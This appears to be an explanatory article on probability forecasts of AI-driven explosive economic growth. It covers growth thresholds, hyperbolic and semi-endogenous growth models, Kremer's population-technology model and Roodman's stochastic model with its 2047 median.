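# Probability forecasts of an AI-driven growth explosion from economic growth models

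## What counts as explosive growth, and what the record of growth shows

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value, at constant prices, of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the worldwide counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), and it has grown by a few per cent a year over the past century. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence capable of doing most human work could raise that rate to 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth or a growth explosion. Others expect AI to change growth little. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, or about 0.2% a year, with others' view that growth above 30% a year is plausible for the whole world.

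Since 2020 a handful of researchers have tried to turn this dispute into dates and probabilities, mostly with models of economic growth. David Roodman and Tom Davidson did much of the groundwork at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon AI might transform society.

### The measure and the threshold

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives two ways to calculate GWP: multiply the world's population by average income, or add up everything the world produces in a year, weighting each item by its value. The two results roughly agree because money spent on goods and services becomes someone's income. GWP can therefore double because population doubles, because average income doubles, or through a combination of the two. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that until 1800 most people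 lived barely above subsistence, so growth in output was mostly growth in population.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent rate of world growth, which NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* puts at 2.7% for 2025 and roughly the same through 2027. The threshold is a convention, and other authors set it differently. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a magazine debate, the definition starts at 20% a year for ten years. That rate is lower than Davidson's, but the definition is stricter in one way, since ten years of 20% growth multiplies output by about six and a single year of 30% growth multiplies it by 1.3.

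*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) keeps the 30% threshold but also requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a war cut GWP from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 84 the following year, growth that year would be 40%, but few people would call that explosive.

Whether some forecasts count as explosive growth depends on the threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) translates published AI scenarios into growth rates and compares them with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. In its version of a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, growth is 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. In another scenario, wages collapse and growth rises to 18% over twenty years. That is below Davidson's threshold, although the economy would then double about every four years. The most cautious scenario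 adds 0.12% a year.

The doubling time at an annual growth rate *g* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + *g*. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) presents a long series of world output in which the fastest decade is the 1960s, at 5% a year. The table's growth rates of 10% and above are therefore faster than any decade in that series.

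| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Income per person in leading economies |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World output since 1900, roughly |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | Twice the world's fastest decade |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 times | The year 2027 in the Aschenbrenner scenario |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Low end for Cotra and for Asterisk |
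| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Davidson's threshold |

Davidson illustrates the last row with two historical examples. Britain and America took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years at that speed. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, might continue at their present pace, as long as other sectors made up the difference.

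GWP is a narrow measure of how AI could change the world. The economist Anton Korinek began *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, by asking "growth in what?", because economists defined GDP and GWP in human-centred terms. Roodman speculates that an AI doing the economic modelling a century from now might also count the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people. AI could also transform the world without speeding up GWP growth first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, that in his main scenario growth stays at 5% a year until that happens.

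### Two records that conflict

Income per person in the United States, which is usually used to represent the leading economies, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Davidson counts the Great Depression as the only real exception. Roodman, who starts in 1820, gets 1.7%. Growth in other rich countries has been less steady. In figures Roodman reproduces, French income per person grew by 4% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. The steady growth is therefore to a fair extent specific to the United States, and even there growth has slowed since 2000.

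If this record continues to 2100, leading economies will keep growing at about 2% a year, and world output will grow slightly faster while population rises and poorer countries catch up. Roodman describes the reasonable version of this view as convergence to 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100, and catch-up growth ends once a country has caught up, as it did in Japan. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would be about seven times as large in 2100 as in 2019, an expansion that would take less than eight years at 30%.

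World output over ten thousand years looks quite different. These averages come from Roodman's series, whose earliest entries are rough estimates.

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
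| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% |
| 1970–2019 | 3.5% |

Davidson summarizes the series with three points, putting growth at 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The last date looks too early, since by Roodman's figures growth averaged a little over 2% between 1870 and 1940 and passed 3% only after 1950. Even with a date after 1950, the second tenfold rise in the growth rate was much faster than the first, taking about 550 years compared with about 6,400.

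To see why extending this record leads to an explosion, start with ordinary exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays fixed and so does the doubling time. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises. A simple equation that fits the long series well is

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is GWP, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. With *B* at zero, growth is exponential. With *B* above zero, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a limited number of years. Output then reaches infinity at a definite date, which is a finite-time explosion. On such a curve the growth rate equals 1 / (*B* × the years left until that date). Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, which puts growth of 0.3% about 600 years before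 the end, growth of 3% about 60 years before it and growth of 30% about six. An economy that follows the curve and has reached 3% is therefore some 55 years away from 30%.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman wrote in 2020 that it had since fallen by half.

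Growth can keep speeding up without output ever becoming infinite. If successive doublings take 20 years, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, so output becomes infinite within that time. If they take 20 years, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the growth rate still rises without limit, but the total time does too, so output is finite at every date. A model of population and technology that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988 can behave in this second way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) stresses this distinction and concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measured growth rates cannot confirm or rule out a finite-time explosion, however steeply they climb. Both kinds of curve pass 30% growth at some point, so the distinction matters less for forecasting whether growth will reach 30%, but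 it matters a good deal for forecasting when.

The evidence for long-run acceleration is weakest in the most recent and best-measured period. World growth peaked in the 1960s and has been lower in every decade since, so the recent part of Roodman's own series, like the record of American incomes, conflicts with that acceleration. But growth also slowed for most of the first millennium CE and later rose far above its old level, and Davidson argues that 120 years of steady or slowing growth are too few to rule out another rise. A rise from 3% to 30% would equal the earlier rise from 0.3% to 3% as a ratio, but in percentage points it would be ten times as large, and nothing in the table comes near it. Davidson gives more weight to the steady record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the long record for more distant dates. On the two trends alone,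 he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. That seems about right, and the raw figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

### What a growth model is

Forecasters also need some account of why output grows. A growth model is a set of equations. One calculates output (GDP or GWP) from inputs, and the others describe how the inputs change from year to year. The usual inputs are labor, capital (machines, buildings), human capital (skills, experience) and the level of technology.

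Some of those changes the model explains from within. Capital is the standard case: people invest a share of output in new equipment while some of the old equipment wears out, so that

change in capital = *s* × output − *δ* × capital

with *s* now the share invested and *δ* the share that wears out. Economists call such an input endogenous. An input is exogenous when the modeller feeds in its path from outside, for instance by copying a United Nations projection of population into the labor column.

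Davidson uses laptops to explain why capital cannot sustain growth by itself. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would benefit most raises output, but once ten billion are in use, another billion hardly help because nobody is left to use them. If capital is the only input whose growth is determined within the model, long-run growth therefore depends on how fast labor and technology grow. If labor grows by 0.5% a year and technology by 2%, output eventually grows by about 2.5% a year, however much people save.

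Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson looked at have this structure, and they typically assume that technology advances at a constant rate, so their steady growth is at least as much an assumption as a finding. Roodman criticizes the whole family of models on the same grounds, saying they produce steady growth only when the modeler builds it in. Endogenous growth models instead explain the growth of technology, and sometimes of population, from within the economy. In some versions, growth speeds up because a bigger economy supports more people and more ideas. These models can explain more of history, but they can also go wrong in more ways.

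### From a model to a probability

A model run once with fixed numbers gives one path and one date, so forecasters add randomness to get probabilities. Roodman runs his equation forward 10,000 times to produce a range of possible histories. In each run, random shocks disturb output at every step, representing events such as a plague or the wheel being invented a thousand years early. The parameters also vary slightly between runs because the data do not determine them exactly.

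Suppose a forecaster records the first year in which growth exceeds 30% in each of 10,000 runs, then sorts the runs by that year. If the 1,000th run reaches 30% in 2045, then 2045 is the 10th percentile, and the forecast gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by that date. If the 5,000th run gets there in 2095, then 2095 is the median, the date by which explosive growth is as likely as not. If 2,000 runs never exceed 30%, they go last, and the forecast gives a 20% chance that explosive growth never happens. A median of 2095 is compatible with both that 20% chance and the 10% chance of explosive growth by 2045.

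A tail probability is the chance that a forecast gives to outcomes far from its middle. For anyone who expects steady growth, 30% a year lies far out in the tail, where there is little or no past experience to go by. If an economist is 90% sure that growth up to 2100 will average less than 5% a year, the chance of explosive growth implied by that answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The answer allows a chance of nearly one in ten of much faster growth, but it also fits a bell curve around 2%, which makes 30% growth practically impossible.

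The spread also reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the forecaster chose to include. Roodman's 10,000 runs account for historical shocks and imprecise parameters but, as he says, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

Forecasters have derived their distributions by fitting endogenous growth models to thousands of years of output data, drawing at random from past changes in the growth rate, projecting forward from data since 1900, simulating the automation of work by AI, or asking experts.

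## How endogenous growth models produce accelerating growth

Endogenous growth models explain the long acceleration of world output with a loop in which a bigger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas make the economy bigger. The percentage growth rate rises only if each round of the loop returns proportionally more than the one before. A savings account with reinvested interest is also a loop, but it grows at a constant percentage rate. In these models, the returns rise because everyone can use an idea at once.

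### Increasing returns

Every factory can use the same solar panel design at once, whereas a machine or a worker can be in only one place. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival. Davidson uses a thought experiment from the growth literature to show what follows from this. If an economy builds a second copy of every factory and hires a second, identical workforce, output doubles without any new inventions, because the new factories use the old designs. If technology also improves so that every factory makes twice as much from the same machines and workers, output quadruples, although machines, workers and technology have each only doubled. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

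Land weakens the effect a little because it can't be doubled like the other inputs. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production equation, doubling capital and labor multiplies output by 2^0.9, or 1.87, and doubling technology as well multiplies output by 3.7 in total.

Increasing returns speed up growth only if the extra output increases the inputs. An input is accumulable if its stock rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable in nearly every growth model. In a society short of food, labor is also accumulable, because a bigger harvest keeps more children alive. Technology is then accumulable too, because more people means more inventors.

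### The one-variable equation and its explosion date

To reduce the loop to one equation, lump capital, labor and technology into a single input *X*, with output *Y* = *X*^*a*. The exponent *a* measures returns to scale, and they are increasing when *a* is above 1. If a fixed share *c* of output goes into making more *X*, then

growth rate of *X* = *c* × *Y* / *X* = *c* × *X*^(*a* − 1)

With *a* equal to 1 the right-hand side is constant and growth is exponential. With *a* above 1 the growth rate rises as *X* accumulates. Output grows *a* times as fast as *X*, so writing everything in terms of output gives the same equation that fits the long record of world output:

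*g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate of output, *s* is *a* × *c* and *B* is (*a* − 1) / *a*. In the factory example the exponents on technology and on everything else each equal 1, so *a* is 2 and *B* is 0.5. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 from the historical data is close to that. At 0.55, output has to grow about 3.5-fold for its growth rate to double.

The explosion date takes one more step. The equation says that output rises each year by *s* × *Y*^(1 + *B*). Consider *Y*^(−*B*), a quantity that shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output is infinite. By the chain rule, it falls by exactly *B* × *s* a year, whatever the level of output. It therefore moves in a straight line from its present value to zero, which takes *Y*₀^(−*B*) / (*B* × *s*) years, where *Y*₀ is output today. Since today's growth rate *g*₀ equals *s* × *Y*₀^*B*, this simplifies to

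years until output is infinite = 1 / (*B* × *g*₀)

Here *g*₀ is the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of 1 plus the annual rate. Annual growth of 3% is a continuous rate of 2.96%, which puts the explosion 62 years away if *B* is 0.55. With the same *B* and annual growth of 2%, the explosion is 92 years away. With growth of 3% and *B* at 0.25, it is 135 years away. Roodman's median date of 2047 is earlier than any of these because his fitted curve implies growth of about 7% in 2020, more than twice the actual rate.

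No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail by the date at which it predicts infinite output. The equation also assumes that reinvestment outpaces depreciation. Roodman simulated an economy with four accumulable inputs (technology, capital, population and human capital), all subject to depreciation or mortality. He ran the simulation twice, starting population at 1 both times and the other inputs at 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stagnated for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the second fell into a poverty trap and decayed. Roodman had chosen the first run's starting value so that the explosion would come around 1800. Close to an explosion, however, depreciation hardly matters and each input comes to follow the one-variable equation, which is part of his case for forecasting with a single variable.

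### Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the loop from two assumptions about people. His production equation, with *A* for technology, *L* for population and *W* for a fixed amount of land, is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*α* × *W*^(1 − *α*)

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: population expands until income per person is back at a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, which gives

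growth rate of *A* = *q* × *L*

where *q* is research productivity per person. Doubling the population doubles the number of inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Because technology sets the size of the population, the two grow in proportion, and the growth rate of population is *q* × *L* / (1 − *α*). This is the one-variable equation again, for population instead of output and with *B* equal to 1.

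Kremer tested the prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to population, using estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. The fitted line passes almost through zero, as the prediction requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Recent observations contribute much of that fit. When he gave more weight to observations covering longer periods, the share of variation explained fell to 62%, but the slope barely changed.

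A theory in which technological growth accelerates regardless of population could produce the same pattern, but only if existing technology helped research very strongly. Kremer calculates that the effect would have to be so strong that the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing close to that happened.

He also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By about 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers.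 Tasmania came last of the four. Its people lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, which is much smaller, the population died out. The chance of four regions falling into the right order at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
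| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's ranking of the regions is impressive, but its numbers are less accurate. When Kremer sets the model to match the Old World, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas. With only five regions, other differences between them could also produce the same ranking. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone might explain why farming developed in Eurasia but not in Australia. The evidence supports a link between population and technology but is far too limited to determine how strong it is.

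### When harder research stops the acceleration

Kremer's research equation leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued that ideas are getting harder to find, citing American data in which research effort has risen steeply while productivity growth has not. Acceleration then depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to offset this growing difficulty.

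Davidson examines this with a simplified version of Roodman's model, in which output feeds capital *K*, labor *L* and technology *A* directly:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^*β* × *W*^(1 − *α* − *β*)

change in *K* = *s*₁ × *Y* − *δ*₁ × *K*

change in *L* = *s*₂ × *Y* − *δ*₂ × *L*

change in *A* = *s*₃ × *A*^φA × *Y* − *δ*₃ × *A*

The *s* terms are the rates at which output turns into each input, and the *δ* terms are depreciation and mortality. The returns-to-research parameter, φA, measures how existing technology affects what a given amount of research spending achieves. If φA is zero, existing technology has no effect, and if φA is negative, each advance makes the next one harder.

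To see when growth accelerates, ignore depreciation and suppose that output grows by 1% a year. Capital and labor then also grow by 1%. Technology grows by only 1 / (1 − φA) per cent, because research spending has to rise by 1 − φA per cent for every 1% that technology has already advanced. The growth of the inputs therefore raises output by *α* + *β* + 1 / (1 − φA) per cent. If that is more than the 1% assumed at the start, each round of growth is faster than the last. Rearranged, the condition for acceleration is

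*α* + *β* > −φA / (1 − φA)

With φA at −3, technology contributes 0.25, so capital and labor must contribute more than 0.75 for growth to accelerate. If population responds to output, their combined exponent is about 0.9 (land accounts for the other 0.1), and growth accelerates. If only capital responds, the exponent is about 0.4, roughly capital's share of income. The total is then 0.65, and the feedback weakens over time, so growth continues only if something outside the feedback loop, such as a growing workforce, sustains it. AI that could replace workers would bring labor's share of the exponent back into the loop.

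The value of −3 is Roodman's recalculation of the figures from Bloom and colleagues, whose own result corresponds to −2.1. The two values differ because they measure research differently. Semi-endogenous growth models, which treat ideas as getting harder to find, usually count researchers, and their parameter φ measures how much harder each researcher's job becomes as technology advances. Roodman counts the output spent on research. Researchers' pay rises as the economy grows, so the same spending hires fewer of them, and φA comes out lower than φ. After the level of technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes nearly nine times as many researchers if φ is −2.1, or sixteen times as much spending if φA is −3.

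Kremer's model has a similar condition once research gets harder. With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates only if the exponent on population exceeds about two-thirds. Kremer's generous estimate of land's share is one-third, which would put the exponent right at that threshold. A smaller land share, or capital as an additional accumulable input, puts the model well within the accelerating range.

How far the result depends on φA can be seen from several values that Roodman and Davidson use.

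| φA | Basis | Exponent needed | Capital and labor respond (0.9) | Only capital responds (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | World output since 10,000 BCE | None | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| −0.5 | Illustration based on an earlier simulation | 0.33 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| −1.3 | World output since 1000 CE | 0.57 | Accelerates | Does not |
| −3 | American research, 1930–2015 | 0.75 | Accelerates | Does not |

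When population responds to output, growth accelerates for any φA above −9, far below every estimate in the table. The last column is less secure. If φA were 0.2 or −0.5, growth should have kept accelerating after population stopped responding to output. Davidson takes the steady growth of the past 120 years as strong evidence against values that high today, and he suspects that the 0.2 estimate includes one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research. That seems reasonable, but it means that the low values are based partly on the slowdown they are meant to explain. Only the American research data in the table support them independently.

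### The demographic transition

From about 1880, fertility in developed countries fell even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output no longer increased the population and instead made people richer and better educated. This removed labor from the feedback loop, which is enough to end the acceleration when φA is −3.

Kremer shows how the loop could end itself. In the fuller version of his model, population growth rises with income up to a point and then falls, because higher wages make time spent on children more expensive and parents invest more in schooling. While the population is small, technology advances slowly enough for births to keep up, which holds income down. As the number of inventors grows, technology eventually advances faster than the population can grow. Income then rises past the turning point, and population growth declines.

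The year 1880 applies to the rich countries. In Kremer's figures, world population growth rose from 0.8% a year around 1900 to 2% in the 1960s and then fell. World output growth peaked in the same decade, which fits the theory, although catch-up growth in Europe and Japan was also fastest then.

Davidson argues that a fall in φ, meaning steeper diminishing returns to research, makes little difference in most of these models, though it is the obvious alternative explanation for the end of the acceleration. The economist Charles Jones used a φ of 0.5 to simulate the past 25,000 years, while modern data suggest about −2. At either value, growth accelerates if population responds to output, but not if population grows at a steady rate independent of output.

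The loop's account of growth in the centuries before 1880 is open to dispute. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth emphasize a structural change around the industrial revolution, which suggests a single step up in growth with no steady acceleration before or after it. Ancient output data are too uncertain to settle the matter. Kremer's evidence from isolated regions supports the loop, but growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicts, which supports the step. Davidson thinks the loop probably played an important part but wasn't the only cause. If growth did rise in steps, another step would still be possible, but forecasters couldn't predict it by extrapolating a past trend.

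### Why growth may slow from here

With population out of the loop, the leading account of modern growth is the semi-endogenous model that Jones published in 1995. Its research equation is

change in *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^φ

where *R* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant and *λ* allows for duplicated effort. Because φ is below 1, each further 1% of technology takes more work than the last. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate is *λ* × *n* / (1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of *R*. With *λ* at 1 and φ at −2.1, the number of researchers has to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to grow by 1%. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) conclude that for practical purposes permanent growth in such models depends entirely on population growth, since it is hard to think of anything else that people cannot manufacture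 and that could keep growing.

If population growth slows over this century as the United Nations expects, these models imply that income growth will slow too. A country can make up for this for a while by moving more of its people into research, but their share cannot exceed 100%. John Fernald and Jones attribute 58% of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of people doing research and another 20% to better education. Using a semi-endogenous model, Kruse-Andersen projected in 2017 that income would grow by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

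American history doesn't neatly fit the theory that population growth explains steady income growth. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth stayed nearly constant. Davidson replies that more countries now contribute to frontier research and that jobs have opened up to women and minorities. These changes could well explain why income growth stayed steady, but they make the theory hard to test. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth.

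### The knife-edge under steady growth

In growth theory, steady growth needs explaining more than acceleration does. In the research equation above, with a constant number of researchers and *λ* set to 1, technology grows exponentially only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is 0.9, technology's growth rate falls towards zero, and if φ is 1.1, the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time. Economists call the requirement that φ be exactly 1 a knife-edge condition.

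There is no obvious reason for φ to be exactly 1. Existing technology gives researchers tools such as computers and the internet, but it also means the easy discoveries have already been made. These two effects have unrelated causes, and Davidson compares expecting them to cancel exactly to expecting an even tennis match between a player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg. Robert Solow, the founder of modern growth theory, said one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect a similar condition to hold in a model driven by capital.

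Growiec, in *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, shows that steady exponential growth needs some knife-edge condition in any growth model, and that adding more complicated dynamics doesn't remove it. Growiec (2010) traces the result through a series of papers by Li, Christiaans and himself. He concludes that if every model with steady growth needs such a condition, needing one is no reason to reject a particular model. Some knife-edge conditions are also easier to accept than others. Semi-endogenous models need population to grow exponentially, which Jones defends on the biological ground that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Population growth was roughly exponential in the twentieth century but is unlikely to be in the twenty-first.

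Growth can stay roughly steady for a century if the opposing forces nearly balance, so the knife-edge condition is less restrictive for a forecast to 2100 than it sounds. Suppose *B* in the one-variable equation is 0.1 rather than zero, and growth starts at 2%. Output becomes infinite after 500 years, but growth reaches only 2.5% after the first 100. If *B* is −0.1, growth falls to 1.7% over the same period. It remains a puzzle why *B* should have been so close to zero for a century when its long-run average is about 0.5.

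Pietro Peretto tried to answer the knife-edge argument in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). In his model, investment in better technology has increasing returns and would make growth explode if the number of firms stayed fixed. But growth also attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Seeking profit, these firms enter at just the rate that keeps growth constant.

Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. First, if a government banned new firms and the economy kept investing a constant share of output in technology, output would become infinite in finite time, which would make the freedom to start a company one of the costliest market failures. Second, the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas in many industries a few companies hold most of the market. The model may also depend on a hidden knife-edge condition.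 It assumes that each firm's fixed cost is exactly proportional to its level of technology, and Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if the cost instead rose with technology to the power 0.9.

Even so, the model shows how market incentives could hold growth steady without a parameter happening to have the right value, and it made Davidson think exponential growth was slightly more likely. He gives about a 25% chance that income in the leading economies will keep growing at around 2% a year until 2100 even if population growth slows, partly because there may be a stabilizing mechanism that economists haven't found.

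## Roodman's random-growth model and its median date of 2047

Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were the first to get a date out of the one-variable equation, in a paper in *Science* in 1960. They applied it to population, using 24 estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years left count down to 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to 13 November, a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out. An exponent so close to 1 makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's model three decades later. The three explained this by communication: flies in a bottle compete for food, but people who can talk to each other can team up against nature, so larger numbers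 help.

The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%, and it also forecast population well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's data and a United Nations estimate for 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
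|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

A forecast of a total can look accurate for years after the process behind it has changed. By 1975 the formula required population growth of 1.9% a year and rising, while actual growth had dropped to 1.8% and was still falling. But population was already above the formula's curve and stayed there until about 1993. In 1987, some twelve years after growth had fallen behind, Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

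The date has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The UN expects the population to peak at roughly 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The US Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

Roodman thinks the failure should humble anyone who attempts a similar forecast, but he also points out that output growth has slowed less than population growth. He regards output as the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, so he repeated the exercise with gross world product (GWP). He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

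### Where the output figures come from

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. That is 4 million people at $400 each, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the cost of bare subsistence. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Between those dates it has only 35 observations the model can use, because Roodman keeps one per decade after 1950, plus 2019.

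For population before 1500, Roodman relies on an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They wrote of their earliest numbers, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other scholars' totals rarely differ from each other by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because many of those scholars copied or adjusted the same earlier figures.

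Data on income per person are even sparser; before 1500, Maddison has world averages only for the years 1 and 1000. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, which gets at least one well-known episode backwards. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Most of the output series is therefore population multiplied by an income figure between $400 and $700.

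He allows for some of this by giving the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. The weights are based on the population uncertainties in a climate-modelling database, which are 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

### Adding a shock at every instant

The model takes the one-variable equation, adds depreciation and then adds chance. In each tiny interval of time *dt*,

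change in *Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1 + *B*) + *δ* × *Y*) × *dt* + *σ* × √(*Y* × *Y*^(1 + *B*)) × *dW*

The first term is reinvestment, which makes growth speed up when *B* is positive. The second is depreciation, with *δ* negative. In the third, *dW* is a random shock that is as likely to be negative as positive, and *σ* scales its effect. Each shock changes *Y* and therefore all later growth.

Roodman chose the odd-looking square root because it makes the equation solvable. Without shocks, the quantity *X* = *Y*^(−*B*) falls in a nearly straight line and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With shocks of this particular size, it follows

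change in *X* = (*b* × *X* + *c*) × *dt* + √(2 × *a* × *X*) × *dW*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are combinations of the original parameters. The mathematician William Feller worked out this process in 1951, and financial economists use it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Its shocks are proportional to the square root of *X*, so they die away as *X* nears zero. Some paths wander upwards, which means that output is shrinking. Those that reach zero stay there in the version that fits the data best.

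Roodman estimated the model's parameters by maximum likelihood. For any set of parameter values, Feller's solution gives the probability density of each observation given the one before, whether the two are 5,000 years apart or nine. The product of these densities is the likelihood of the whole series, and Roodman chose the values that maximize it. To test whether this improved on the least-squares method Kremer had used, he simulated histories with a known *B*. The least-squares estimates of *B* had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood.

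At the fitted values, *X* was about 0.00207 in 2019 and drifts down by about 0.000072 a year. At that pace it reaches zero in a little over 28 years, which matches the median date of 2047.

### The results, and what one in 10^69 means

The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A likelihood test firmly rejects a version of the model with exponential growth. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and Roodman gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side.

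Growth passes 30% a year before output becomes infinite, and the earlier date is the one that matters for comparing forecasts. Davidson's report puts the first year above 30% at 2034, 2043 and 2065 for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, though it also gives slightly different figures for the same model. The median dates for 30% growth and infinite output are only four years apart, while the interval on the smooth curve is six or seven years, probably because the two dates come from somewhat different runs.

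When Roodman starts 10,000 simulated histories in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The fit is close, but the test is not very demanding, because he had fitted the model to the same data and the simulated histories vary extremely widely. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. The median explosion year in the simulations is 1527.

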